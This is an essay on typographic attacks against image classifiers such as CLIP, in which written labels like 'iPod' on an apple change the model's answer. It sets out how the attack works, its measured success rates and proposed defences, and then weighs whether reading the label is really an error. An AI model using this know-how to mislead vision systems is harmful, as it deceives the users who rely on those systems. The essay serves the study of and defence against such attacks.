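# Whether reading a label on an object is an error for image classifiers

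## How a classifier names an object, and what could make its answer wrong

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, stuck a paper note with "iPod" written on it to a Granny Smith apple and gave an image classifier a photograph of the apple. The classifier answered "iPod", and the researchers counted that as an error.

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a name for what is in it. Writing on an object, such as a medicine box, is often good evidence of what the object is, and nobody had told this classifier whether writing should count. To judge whether calling the apple an iPod was the failure it appears to be, it helps to know how the classifier arrived at that name and what standard would make it wrong.

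### Learning from captions

The classifier was CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021 and that scores how well a caption matches an image. The name now also covers other models trained the same way. Earlier classifiers mostly learned from pictures that people had sorted by hand into fixed categories. More than 25,000 workers annotated 14 million images for ImageNet, the best-known collection of this kind, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead took 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, and trained CLIP to predict which text went with which image.

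CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training adjusts both encoders so that an image's vector points in a similar direction to its own caption's vector, but not to those of other captions.

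In each round the encoders process a batch of N images and their N captions, and the training program computes the cosine for every possible pairing. Write a_ij for the cosine between image i and caption j. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, give the probability that the model assigns to the true caption of image i as

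$$P_i = \frac{\exp(a_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(a_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where τ, the temperature, is a number that sets how sharply the formula separates similar scores. The quantity that training pushes down is the average of −log P_i, together with the same average taken the other way round, from captions to images. It falls when true pairs become more similar or when mismatched pairs become less so. Because everything turns on the contrast between the true pair and the false ones, researchers call this contrastive training. OpenAI describes the task as picking the one text, out of 32,768 randomly sampled snippets, that really accompanied the image.

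No term in the formula represents objects. The right answer for an image is whatever text appeared beside it on the web, which may name the object pictured or the occasion, or repeat the words printed on a sign. The wrong captions are drawn at random, so most have nothing to do with the image. The task is therefore usually coarse, such as telling a caption about an apple from one about a football match. Random captions will seldom require the much finer choice between two captions that each fit a different part of the same picture.

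### From captions to object names

Zero-shot classification turns this caption-matcher into a classifier without further training. The user writes down a list of possible names, and the procedure selects the one whose text the model scores closest to the image. Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick (2022), in *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual steps, and the published code, also under the name OpenAI's *CLIP*, carries them out in a few lines:

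1. The image encoder turns the photograph into a vector v.
2. The program inserts each candidate name into a template, "a photo of a {name}", and the text encoder turns each resulting phrase into a vector t.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity between v and each t.
4. It multiplies the cosines by 100 and applies a function called the softmax, which converts them into percentages that add up to 100. The name with the highest percentage is the answer.

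For a candidate k the last step amounts to

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(100\cos(v,t_k))}{\sum_j \exp(100\cos(v,t_j))}$$

This is the training formula with a list of names in place of the batch of captions. The factor of 100 is 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. CLIP learns τ during training, and Mager and colleagues note that it starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.01.

Suppose the list has only two names on it, and the photograph of the labelled apple has a cosine of 0.30 with "a photo of a iPod" and 0.25 with "a photo of a Granny Smith". (The figures are invented, and the bad grammar comes from the template.) Multiplying by 100 gives 30 and 25. The share for "iPod" is then

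$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{25}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5}} \approx 0.993$$

or 99.3%, which leaves 0.7% for the apple. That sounds like near certainty, and it rests on a difference of 0.05 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1.

Cosines of this size are ordinary for CLIP. *LAION-400M* (2021), an open collection of captioned web images, excludes every pair with a cosine below 0.3, a threshold chosen by looking at examples. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports cosines below 0.35 for 91.9% of the pairs in COCO, a widely used set of photographs with captions written by people. So 0.30 is a fairly good match and 0.25 a slightly weak one. The lopsided percentage is ordinary too. In the sample output OpenAI publishes with its code, a picture scores 99.3% for "a diagram", 0.4% for "a dog" and 0.3% for "a cat". By the formula, the cosines for the diagram and the dog differ by about 0.055.

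Most of the apparent confidence comes from the scale factor. With the same two cosines, "iPod" would get 67% at CLIP's starting temperature and 51% at a temperature of 1. Mager and colleagues describe a low temperature as winner-takes-all, because it magnifies small gaps in similarity until one candidate has nearly all the probability.

The percentage also depends on which names are on the list. The softmax uses only the differences between cosines, so values of 0.10 and 0.05, which would mean that neither phrase fits the picture well, would also produce 99.3%. If the user adds a third name that also scores 0.30, "iPod" drops from 99.3% to 49.8%, although the photograph is the same. OpenAI found a serious case of this when it gave CLIP a list that mixed labels for race with a few terms such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put about 32.3% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under into the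 offensive categories, and the figure fell to about 8.7% when the researchers added "child" to the list.

The 99.3% figure measures how strongly the model favours one caption over the others that someone supplied, so it is not the probability that the object on the table is an iPod.

### Models that receive a question

This procedure has no place for a question, so a user who wants the object named rather than the writing on it can only hint at that through the choice of names and the wording of the template. The hint has limited effect because CLIP's two encoders work separately. As Menon and colleagues point out, rewording the candidates changes the text vectors but not the image vector.

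A chat-style vision model, which papers often call a large vision-language model (LVLM), is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers questions in words. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical three-part design. A vision encoder turns regions of the image into vectors, a small connecting network merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one, and a language model processes the result. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in the previous version of this system, the image vectors join the language model's input in the same way as the vectors for words, and the model uses both as it writes its answer.

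The person can therefore ask "What object is on the table?" or "What word is on the note?" about the same photograph. The first is an object question, about what is present, and the second is a text question, about what is written in the image. Qwen3-VL's developers trained it for both, using data that included visual question answering and a set of 30 million images for reading text. A wrong answer from such a model is easier to identify than one from CLIP, because it can be checked against an explicit question.

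The two designs are still closely related. The vision encoder in Qwen3-VL is a version of SigLIP-2, which belongs to the CLIP family, and it processes the image before the question plays any part. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 70 encoders in combination with three language models. They stress that the encoder determines which visual information reaches the language model. The question can direct the language model to the note or to the fruit, but it can't recover a detail that the encoder has dropped.

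### What counts as a typographic attack

Goh and colleagues introduced the term "typographic attack" for what they did to the apple. In the post accompanying their paper, OpenAI reported that even photographs of handwritten text can often fool the model, and that the attack requires only pen and paper. OpenAI also referred to "absurd classifications" in the post.

Later definitions of the term also imply that the model's answer is wrong. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes an attacker inserting text into an image "to maliciously alter a model's behavior". *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which concerns household robots, says that the printed text "semantically overrides the model's visual judgment". This second wording assumes that the model had made a visual judgment and should have kept it. Menon and colleagues instead describe the added text as offering the model a second task, reading, which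 competes with the task the user had in mind. On that description, the model may have done the reading task correctly, even though nobody meant to ask for it.

A typographic attack adds readable text to a scene or image so that a model names what is written instead of the object itself. This definition leaves open whether the model's answer is an error. The misleading word is called the attack word. Scene text is a broader category that covers any readable writing in a photograph, whether a manufacturer printed it on the object, a shopkeeper put it nearby or an attacker added it later.

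### Four standards for a right answer

To call a classifier's answer wrong is to measure it against something, and there are at least four candidates.

One standard for judging the answer is what the object is. An apple with an "iPod" label stuck to it is still an apple, so calling it an iPod is false. The great advantage of this standard is that it doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. Its weakness is that it rules out false answers but doesn't choose among the true ones. "Granny Smith", "apple", "fruit" and "food" are all true of the same object, and "paper" is true of the label in the same photograph.

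The right answer depends partly on what the user wants to know, which might be the variety if they are sorting fruit or the word on the label if they are checking labels. With a chat-style model, the question usually makes this fairly clear. With zero-shot classification, one has to infer it from the list of names. A list of a thousand kinds of object suggests that the user wants the object named, but it is much less clear what the list implies about the evidence the classifier may use.

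A benchmark replaces both of these with an answer key, the list of answers it counts as correct. If a paper reports that a model is 80% accurate, the model's answers matched the key on 80% of the images. Testing at scale requires a key, but the people who write it have to choose one wording. Radford and colleagues mention that "crane" in ImageNet could mean the bird or the construction machine. A model given only the word cannot determine which meaning is correct.

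The last standard is what the training objective rewarded. CLIP was trained to match images with the text that accompanied them. If people on the web tend to caption pictures with the words visible in them, then training rewarded a high score for "iPod", and the score is correct by this standard. How often people do this is an empirical question about the captions. The answer could explain why the model behaves as it does, but a user with an apple in front of them has no particular reason to care what the training rewarded.

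An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another even when there is no note or attacker. Menon and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph that CLIP labelled "swing", which was wrong by the key because the key has "baseball player". "Swing" is also wrong as the name of a thing, but it is a good name for what a batter does, and Menon and colleagues take CLIP to have solved a different task from the intended one. The answer would suit a picture editor looking for action shots but not someone cataloguing people by occupation. It could also fit the training objective, since a web page could easily pair that photograph with a caption about the player's swing.

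## An apple with a paper note saying "iPod"

Goh and colleagues deliberately mislabelled several everyday objects, including an apple. They worked mostly with RN50-x4, a mid-sized version of CLIP, and took the candidate names from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include both "Granny Smith" and "iPod". Without the note, CLIP classified the apple correctly. With the note, it classified the apple as an "iPod" with near certainty, according to DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2021). Gizmodo (2021) noted that the model was more confident with the note than without it.

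The researchers had reason to expect something like this, because they had found many single units, called neurons, in CLIP's image encoder that respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. One responds to spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to a picture of the word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. If a neuron responds to a thing and to its written name, writing the name on something else should push the classifier towards that thing. Goh and colleagues credit the idea of trying this to Alec Radford, CLIP's developer, who had noticed that the model was learning to read.

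### How often the trick works

A few photographs of labelled objects can't show how often the attack succeeds, so the team automated it. A program printed a word eight times, always in the same positions, on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if the target category became the classifier's top answer. Photographs that the classifier had already put in that category didn't count.

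| Printed text | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The classifier got 74.2% of the pictures right when they had no text printed on them. The attack rates are for words the team selected because they worked. It found some by looking for neurons sensitive to particular text, and others, including "iPod", by searching the shorter ImageNet names. An average word would presumably fool the classifier less often.

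The rates in the table also come from a linear probe, which is a different kind of classifier from the one tested on the apple. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes CLIP's image features as input and learns the categories from labelled photographs. It doesn't compare the image with written names.

In one published example, with "iPod" printed over a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. In another, with "pizza" printed over a chihuahua, "pizza" got 83.7% and "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%. "Pretzel", "broccoli" and "hot dog" also entered the top answers, so the text had shifted the result towards food in general, not only pizza. "Chihuahua" was still the highest-scoring breed of dog, so the dog in the image still affected the model's scores.

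Later in March 2021, Noever and Noever tried many variations of the attack in *Reading Isn't Believing*, laying text over images digitally. The model classified an apple with "bee" written on it as a bee with more than 98% confidence. It still answered "bee" when they wrote "beetle", which was not on the list of possible answers by itself. But when they changed "Granny" to "Grannie" in a label, the model's answer matched the image again.

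It's hard to explain both results with one account of how CLIP reads. ImageNet has several beetles, such as the dung beetle, that are closer in meaning to "beetle" than a bee is. "Bee" is closer only in spelling. That fits Goh and colleagues' description of neurons that respond to strings of letters according to how closely they match. But "Grannie" is also very close in spelling to "Granny", and there the effect disappeared. A person would make neither mistake. The size of the label also matters. Noever and Noever found that a small "bike" over a picture of a Model T Ford made CLIP less certain without changing its answer, while a larger "mountain bike" did change it. These are single pictures that two people built to fool the model, so they show that an effect can happen but are little evidence of how common it is.

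### Why it looks like an error

The apple is in plain view, and CLIP chose its exact name from the list before the note was added. When OpenAI called classifications like "iPod" "absurd", it was judging them by what the object is, the most obvious standard for a right answer. A label can sometimes be better evidence of that than appearance, but a handwritten note on a piece of fruit is unlikely to be.

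The rise in confidence also looks bad. Someone who sees an apple and reads "iPod" has conflicting evidence and should be less sure what the object is than someone who sees only the apple, but CLIP's top percentage rose when the label was added. The percentages only compare captions, but a user who took them for probabilities about the object would be misled in a case that called for caution.

Goh and colleagues compare the behaviour to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and make more mistakes when naming the colour of ink that spells the name of a different colour. The team gave CLIP the same kind of image, with colour names as the possible answers, and it had a very high error rate. They note that CLIP, unlike a person, cannot slow down for a harder case.

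Calling CLIP's answer an error, as the comparison with human slips in the Stroop test suggests, assumes an instruction that CLIP never received. People in a Stroop experiment are told to name the ink, but CLIP is given only a list of colours. If the word "green" appears in red ink, "red" and "green" are both on the list and both relate to the picture, and nothing in the procedure specifies which to report.

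### The caption argument

Three days after the paper came out, a Twitter thread similarly objected that CLIP had learned from captions, and that an apple with a large "iPod" label would more naturally be captioned "iPod" than "Granny Smith". The thread traced part of the problem to the distinction between use and mention.

To use a word is to refer to something with it, as in "she lost her iPod". To mention a word is to talk about it or display it, as in "'iPod' has four letters". The note on the apple displays a word. A shopper who says "that's an iPod" uses the word and is wrong, but one who says "that says 'iPod'" mentions it and is right. When a classifier can output only names from a list, the answer "iPod" doesn't show whether the word is being used or mentioned. People take it as use because they wanted to know what the object was.

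Shah had independently reached much the same view. He disliked the word "attack" because it suggested that CLIP was making an elementary mistake. He wrote that CLIP quite possibly "knows" there is an apple with a note on it, and picks "iPod" because it has to complete a caption with a single ImageNet name. He warned against saying that CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod. The writer Gwern Branwen went further in a reply, saying that these were attacks "only in the most generous interpretation possible" and that reading the text was to the model's credit.

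The claim about captions is believable for the apple. Someone posting that photograph would probably be posting it because of the note, so the caption would very likely include the word "iPod". The pun on Apple, the company that makes the iPod, could in principle have helped the attack, but the word also worked on the meerkat, which has no such connection. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) gives the same explanation for typographic attacks in general, that web captions often repeat the words visible in a picture. However, it treats this as a defect in the training data, whereas Branwen saw a skill.

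The argument shows less than its supporters suggest, partly because the candidate caption is usually a phrase like "a photo of an iPod" rather than the bare word "iPod". In ordinary English, that phrase refers to the device, so it is false of the photograph. The argument therefore needs the further claim that CLIP's training gave it little reason to separate the phrase from the bare word. This is plausible, because the training task mostly contrasted a true caption with unrelated ones, but it shows only that CLIP never learned why the caption is wrong.

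Words such as "trash" and "meow" are a bigger problem. If "meow" is printed across a photograph of a lorry, a caption might well quote the word, but no sensible caption would call the picture a Siamese cat. In such cases the word leads the model to name a kind of object that is nowhere in the picture, not just to repeat the text. This is close to what people mean when they say that the model has confused a word with a thing.

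The success rates for those words came from the linear probe. It had learned from labelled photographs to name ImageNet categories, so it had no caption to complete and there was much less doubt about what its answer should be. It still followed the text up to 95.4% of the time. This may well be because the probe works from features that CLIP learned from captions, and ordinary ImageNet photographs gave it few chances to learn that writing can mislead, but that doesn't make "waste container" a good answer for a picture of a dog.

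### Adding a name for the whole scene

If the problem is that the list has no name for an apple with a note on it, the obvious fix is to add one. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine-learning papers, had announced a "super easy fix" of this general kind in a short video. The Twitter thread credited the video as its inspiration and Branwen with bringing up use and mention. It proposed adding candidates that mention the label, such as "an apple with a note that says 'iPod'". After some experimenting, the thread's author found wording that seemed to work on a small set of pictures.

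Branwen told Shah that the problem was "already solved", and Shah agreed to tell his readers that better wording had demonstrated that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with paper on it. But the thread's author admitted that the wording did not work for every example in OpenAI's post, and wondered whether it worked for only a few kinds of picture. The author guessed that larger models and better wording would help. The test also used ViT-B-32, a different version of CLIP from the RN50-x4 that Goh and colleagues had studied.

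Suppose that the remedy does work on the apple. What has it changed? Take the invented cosines from the earlier example, 0.30 for "iPod" and 0.25 for "Granny Smith", and let the new candidate score 0.33. Its share is

$$\frac{e^{33}}{e^{33}+e^{30}+e^{25}} \approx 0.952$$

so it wins easily with 95.2%. "iPod" drops to 4.7% and "Granny Smith" to about 0.03%. But "iPod" is still ahead of "Granny Smith" by a factor of 148, just as it was before. This has to be so, because for any two candidates i and j

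$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \exp\big(100\,(\cos(v,t_i)-\cos(v,t_j))\big)$$

and no other candidate appears in the formula. Adding a name can take the first place away from "iPod". It cannot make the model favour "Granny Smith" over "iPod". The user gets the right object only because a person has decided beforehand that the long candidate counts as an apple.

That person also has to guess what the note will say. Pairing each of the 1,000 ImageNet names with a note bearing each of the other 999 would add 999,000 candidates and still miss "trash" and "meow", which aren't on the list. A better version has a person or another program read the note first, then mentions the writing in every candidate. The choice is then between "an apple with the word 'iPod' on it" and "an iPod with the word 'iPod' on it". Both match the writing, so any remaining difference should come mostly from the object. Because every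 phrase has changed, the ranking of "apple" and "iPod" can change too.

Even if the long candidate, "an apple with a note that says 'iPod'", scored highest, that would be weak evidence that CLIP distinguishes use from mention. The phrase contains "apple" and "iPod", and the picture contains an apple and the word "iPod". A program that detected only which topics were present, and not which was the fruit and which was the writing, would also give the phrase a high score. A fairer test would add the reverse, "an iPod with a note that says 'apple'", and check whether it scores lower.

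Attempts to fix the problem through the text encoder alone have partly succeeded. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) replaces manually chosen wording with a prefix learned from examples, and reaches 64.52% accuracy on real photographs of mislabelled objects.

### Whether CLIP registers the fruit and the word separately

Research on CLIP's neurons provides better evidence for Shah's original caution. Goh and colleagues made images of plain words and compared the neurons' responses to them. For one pair of words, the responses had a similarity of about 0.98, mostly because both images showed black text on a white background. The similarity dropped to 0.52 when the team subtracted the average response to 10,000 such images. So the neurons respond very strongly to the fact that an image consists of writing, as well as to what the writing means. But a neuron that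 responds alike to a spider and to the word "spider" can't distinguish them by itself, so if CLIP distinguishes them, it does so across many neurons.

*Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, an early version of *Dyslexify* (2025), located the parts of the image encoder that carry information about written words and switched them off. This raised accuracy on a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading text by up to 19.6%, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed high. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a similar intervention with an adjustable strength. It removes the most information about words at full strength, yet it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0 to 0.5 points on three large CLIP models.

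Suppressing CLIP's ability to read did not badly damage its ability to recognise objects, as it should have if both depended on the same machinery. In many of these pictures, then, the information about the object must have been available, but the word outscored it. This is good reason to avoid saying that CLIP mistook the fruit for a music player, as a person might in bad light. But a system that answers "iPod" still gives its user the wrong name, even if it has the information to name the apple.

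### A fair caption and a wrong classification

"iPod" is a passable caption for the photograph. It picks out what is unusual about the image and would help someone searching a collection for pictures containing that word. It is still the wrong classification of the object, but a model that matches images to captions could choose it even if it had recognized the apple.

The lack of a name for the whole scene is a weaker excuse for answering "iPod" than it first appears. With ImageNet's list, CLIP had to leave something out, but it could have left out the note. "Granny Smith" is incomplete but true, while "iPod" is false as a name for the object. The excuse would be much better if the list had offered only "iPod", "library" and "pizza", because every name would then be false of the fruit and only "iPod" would have any connection to the picture. If the list does include "an apple with a note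 that says 'iPod'", that is the best answer both as a caption and as a description of what is there, and there is little reason to choose plain "iPod".

Reading the label is not a fault in itself. In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Stanislav Fort handwrote the names of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, on paper and pasted the correct name onto each test picture. A deer, for example, got a sticker saying "deer". According to Shah's summary, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Those answers were correct, although CLIP may have reached many of them the same way it reached "iPod". A classifier could get a perfect score on these pictures by reading only the stickers, as long as the stickers were accurate.

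## Packages, shop signs and source tags: when text is evidence of what a thing is

The deer in Fort's test picture was in full view, so a human viewer learned nothing new from its sticker. People rely much more on writing when things look alike. A pharmacy shelf may hold two white cartons of the same size, from the same manufacturer, with different drugs inside. Without opening them, a person can tell which is which only by reading the name and dose, and a classifier that ignored the writing would have to guess.

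Years before CLIP, researchers were building programs that read signs and packages to help identify what an image shows, and they considered this an improvement. Their experiments give some idea of how much text can help beyond appearance alone.

### Shop fronts and bottles

*Con-Text*, by Karaoglu, Tao and colleagues, gives the example of three shop fronts. The first, a business called DJ Subs, looks like the second, a Starbucks. The third is also a Starbucks but looks different. A classifier that relies on appearance will pair the first two, while one that reads the signs will pair the two Starbucks shops.

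Their dataset, also called Con-Text, has 24,255 ImageNet photographs of businesses in 28 categories, such as café, pharmacy and pawnshop. The team trained one classifier on image features, another on the letters that a text-reading program found in the pictures, and a third on both. They compared the classifiers by mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the test pictures that belong to a category ahead of those that don't, averaged over all the categories. A perfect ranking scores 100%. Image features alone scored 60.3%, text alone 28.4%, and the two together 70.7%.

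Classifying by text alone worked badly, largely because many of the pictures have none. Only 21% of the bistro pictures had any visible text, against 89% of the dry cleaner pictures. But adding text improved the results for 26 of the 28 categories. The order of the letters mattered too. Text alone scored 13.1% when the team recorded only which pairs of letters occurred in a picture, so that TAPE and PEAT came out the same, and 24.8% when they also recorded where the letters were. So the benefit came from something close to reading, not just from detecting that a shop had a sign.

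In *Integrating Scene Text and Visual Appearance for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2017) used the meanings of whole words instead of letters. Their network also learned to weight each word by its relevance to the picture. In one photograph of a bakery, "cakes" and "pastries" received nearly all the weight and "open" almost none. Precision on Con-Text rose from 61.3% to 79.6%. It rose from 49.0% to 93.3% for dry cleaners, but only from 81.4% to 81.8% for massage parlours.

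Bai and colleagues then split the test pictures into those with readable text, about 42%, and those without. Precision rose from 52.8% to 79.0% on the pictures with text and from 65.8% to 71.7% on the rest. Most of the overall gain therefore came from text in the test pictures, but the network can't have improved on the pictures without text by reading. The researchers think the way they trained the combined network may also have improved its visual features.

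Bai and colleagues also collected a second dataset, Drink Bottle, with 18,488 pictures of 20 kinds of drink. *MCFNet* (2025), which tests a newer system on the same two datasets, describes the bottles as highly similar in appearance, with different brand names. In Bai and colleagues' tests, using the text raised precision on Drink Bottle from 63.1% to 72.8%, a smaller gain than on the first dataset. They attribute the smaller gain to low resolution and unusual lettering, which made the words harder to read.

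*Multi-Modal Reasoning Graph for Scene-Text Based Fine-Grained Image Classification and Retrieval* (Mafla, Dey and colleagues, 2020) provides the cleanest test of what text contributes, because it compares two systems that both examine many regions of each picture and differ only in whether they also use the text.

| Study | Dataset | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karaoglu and colleagues | Con-Text | 60.3% | 70.7% |
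| Bai and colleagues | Con-Text | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| Bai and colleagues | Drink Bottle | 63.1% | 72.8% |
| Mafla and colleagues | Con-Text | 72.9% | 82.5% |
| Mafla and colleagues | Drink Bottle | 75.0% | 77.5% |

With the stronger visual system, text still added nearly 10 points for shop fronts but only 2.5 for bottles. Mafla and colleagues then gave the system the position of each word and object in the picture, and precision rose again, to 85.8% for shop fronts and 79.9% for bottles. A word's position helps show whether it is a label. They point out that writing at the top of a building often names the type of business, while writing elsewhere may not.

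These datasets suit classifiers that read text. *Knowledge Mining with Scene Text for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2022) notes that all their categories are products or places of business, whose text gives obvious clues. A gain of 10 points is unlikely on photographs of birds.

Reading text can also lead to a wrong answer when nobody is trying to deceive. In Bai and colleagues' picture of a dry cleaner, the text-reading program missed the word "laundromat" but found "cigarettes", and the system answered "tobacco shop". The program had read "cigarettes" correctly, and the word presumably referred to something on sale nearby.

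### Telling products apart in 2025 and 2026

Shops now want systems that can recognise thousands of products, including new ones. *Unitail* (2022), a dataset of retail photographs, sorts its products into ten broad groups, such as pharmacy, and then into much finer categories. Many of the fine categories depend on text, so the dataset excludes products too blurred to read. This was sensible for labelling, but it makes the dataset easier than recognising products in a real shop.

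Maminta and Atienza (2026), in *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models*, tested 190 CLIP-type models on 409 grocery products. Each model compared a photograph with a written description of every product and ranked the descriptions. The best model, a version of SigLIP 2, put the right description first 77.0% of the time and in the top five 94.5% of the time. A version of the original CLIP put it first 56.8% of the time. They conclude that the models find the right group of products easily but struggle to rank near-identical ones within it. They didn't test how much of the gap between first-place and top-five accuracy better reading would close.

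Matching wine labels comes closer to a test of reading, because the labels differ mostly in printed text and layout. Huang (2026), in *When Does Geometric View Synthesis Help Wine Label Retrieval?*, gave each model one reference photograph for each of 1,000 labels and tested how well it matched 4,295 photographs taken by users. SigLIP 2, which learned from images with captions, matched 94.7% correctly without further training. DINO, which learned from images alone, matched 34.1%. One would expect this gap if learning from captions teaches a model to use writing, but the DINO model is also older and smaller, and a model could match many labels by layout without recognising any words.

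Appearance can mislead here as well. Huang tried reordering the best candidates by counting small visual details that matched. When this replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the wrong label was typically from the same producer and had the same design, so most details matched even though the product name or year that distinguished the two labels was different.

A separate text-reading program didn't help either. On 100 trial photographs, SigLIP 2 alone got 94 right, but only 88 when Huang used the program's output to reorder the top five candidates, and 84 with the top ten. This was one fairly simple program, though, and Huang cites another study in which text helped with near-identical groceries. Labels help only when they are read correctly, and real packages are hard to read. *Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening* (2026) lists glare,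 curved surfaces, small print and multiple languages among the difficulties. *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that the text on individual products is frequently unreadable in photographs of whole shelf sections.

A model can also make mistakes by reading only part of a label. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of product descriptions by vision-language models, includes a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero. One description called it Dr Pepper and three called it Pepsi. All four mentioned blue packaging and included the word "zero". The models may have read "zero" and guessed the brand from the colour of the box.

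### Why a printed label deserves trust

The name on a food package is usually right because whoever put it there knew the contents and had a legal reason to be accurate. In the United States, the rule is section 101.3 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Identity labeling of food in packaged form*, which the government publishes online in the eCFR.

The rule requires the main panel of a food package to state what the food is. The maker must use the name prescribed by law, or the common or usual name if the law prescribes none, or a suitable description if neither exists. The words must be in bold type, at a size reasonably related to the most prominent print on the panel. If a food resembles another, substitutes for it and is nutritionally inferior, its label must carry the word "imitation" immediately before the name of the food it imitates, or the law treats it as misbranded.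 A program that reads the name but misses "imitation" will therefore misidentify the food, even though the label is accurate.

The rule requires fewer words on the label when buyers can see for themselves what is in the package. A maker who sells a food whole, sliced and diced must state which form the package contains, unless the form is visible through the container or shown in a suitable picture. If a food has no common name but its nature is obvious, the label may use a fanciful name in public use.

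This makes false labels rarer, at least on packaged food sold in the United States, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular package holds what its label says. It also doesn't apply to a handwritten note on an apple.

### Weighing the label against the look

How much a label should count depends on how reliable it is and on how much the object's appearance has already settled. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Its odds form compares two hypotheses. Let I stand for "this is an iPod" and A for "this is an apple". After seeing evidence E, the odds are

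$$\frac{P(I\mid E)}{P(A\mid E)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(E\mid I)}{P(E\mid A)}$$

The first fraction on the right gives the odds before the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. Suppose half of all iPod boxes carry a certain label and one in 2,000 apple boxes carries it by mistake. The label's likelihood ratio is then 0.5 divided by 0.0005, or 1,000 to 1 in favour of an iPod.

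A photograph supplies two pieces of evidence, the look of the object and the text on it. If they are independent in a sense explained below, their likelihood ratios simply multiply:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \text{ratio from the look} \times \text{ratio from the text}$$

All the numbers in the following examples are illustrative. Take even starting odds and the label just described.

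The first object is a plain sealed box that could as easily hold an apple as an iPod. Its look favours neither, so its ratio is 1. The odds in favour of an iPod are

$$1 \times 1 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

or 1,000 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. Anyone who refused to read the label would be left with a coin toss.

The second object is an apple in plain view, with the same label stuck to it. Suppose its look is a million times more probable for an apple than for an iPod. The odds in favour of an iPod are now

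$$1 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 1{,}000 = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

so "apple" wins by 1,000 to 1.

The label is equally strong evidence on the box and on the fruit, and a sound reasoner takes it into account both times. On the box, it determines the answer. On the fruit, it reduces the odds of an apple from a million to one to a thousand to one, which lowers the probability from 99.9999% to 99.9% and doesn't change the answer. When the apple was labelled, CLIP's answer did change, and its top percentage went up. On this account, CLIP was right to give the note some weight but gave it too much compared with the fruit. If the apple were a dim shape that favoured "apple" by only 100 to 1, the same label would make the odds 10 to 1 in favour of "iPod", and that would be the better answer.

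The multiplication assumes that the look and the text are independent once we know what the object is. All iPods must be equally likely to carry the label, whatever their look, and the same must hold for apples. In symbols, with L for the look and T for the text, P(T | L, I) = P(T | I), and likewise for A.

The assumption often fails. People label things that are hard to identify, so a note saying "iPod" is much more likely on a closed box of iPods than on an iPod in plain view. A figure of 1,000 to 1 that is right for boxes is probably too high for a visible object, and lowering it would make "apple" even more likely.

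A classifier can also err by treating repeated text as independent evidence. Goh and colleagues' automated attack printed its word eight times on each photograph. Eight independent labels, each with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1, would have a combined ratio of 10 to the power of 24. But if one person or program printed the same word eight times, the last seven copies add almost nothing, so the classifier's score should not keep climbing with each copy. If somebody is known to be attaching false labels on purpose, the label is more likely to appear on an apple, and its likelihood ratio drops.

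### A reasonable answer that is false

Even a strong label is sometimes wrong, and then a careful reader will be wrong too. A well-known experiment in child psychology depends on this. As Barreau and Morton (1999) describe it, an experimenter shows a three-year-old a tube labelled Smarties, a brand of small chocolate sweets, asks what is inside, and then reveals that it holds pencils.

The test comes from *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (Perner, Leekam and Wimmer, 1987), a study of whether young children understand that someone can believe something false. Once they have seen the pencils, most three-year-olds can't recall that they first thought the tube held Smarties. Younger three-year-olds still had trouble with false beliefs when they remembered the essential facts and when the researchers had taken care to prevent them from misunderstanding the question. Perner, Leekam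 and Wimmer concluded that the children lacked a concept and had not merely forgotten something.

The child's first answer is the useful part for judging a classifier. "Smarties" was false, but it was the answer the evidence best supported. A child who guessed "pencils" on seeing the closed tube would have been right by luck. If a benchmark included a photograph of the closed tube with "pencils" as the correct answer, a model that said "Smarties" would be marked wrong for a sensible answer, even though nothing in the photograph shows that the tube holds pencils.

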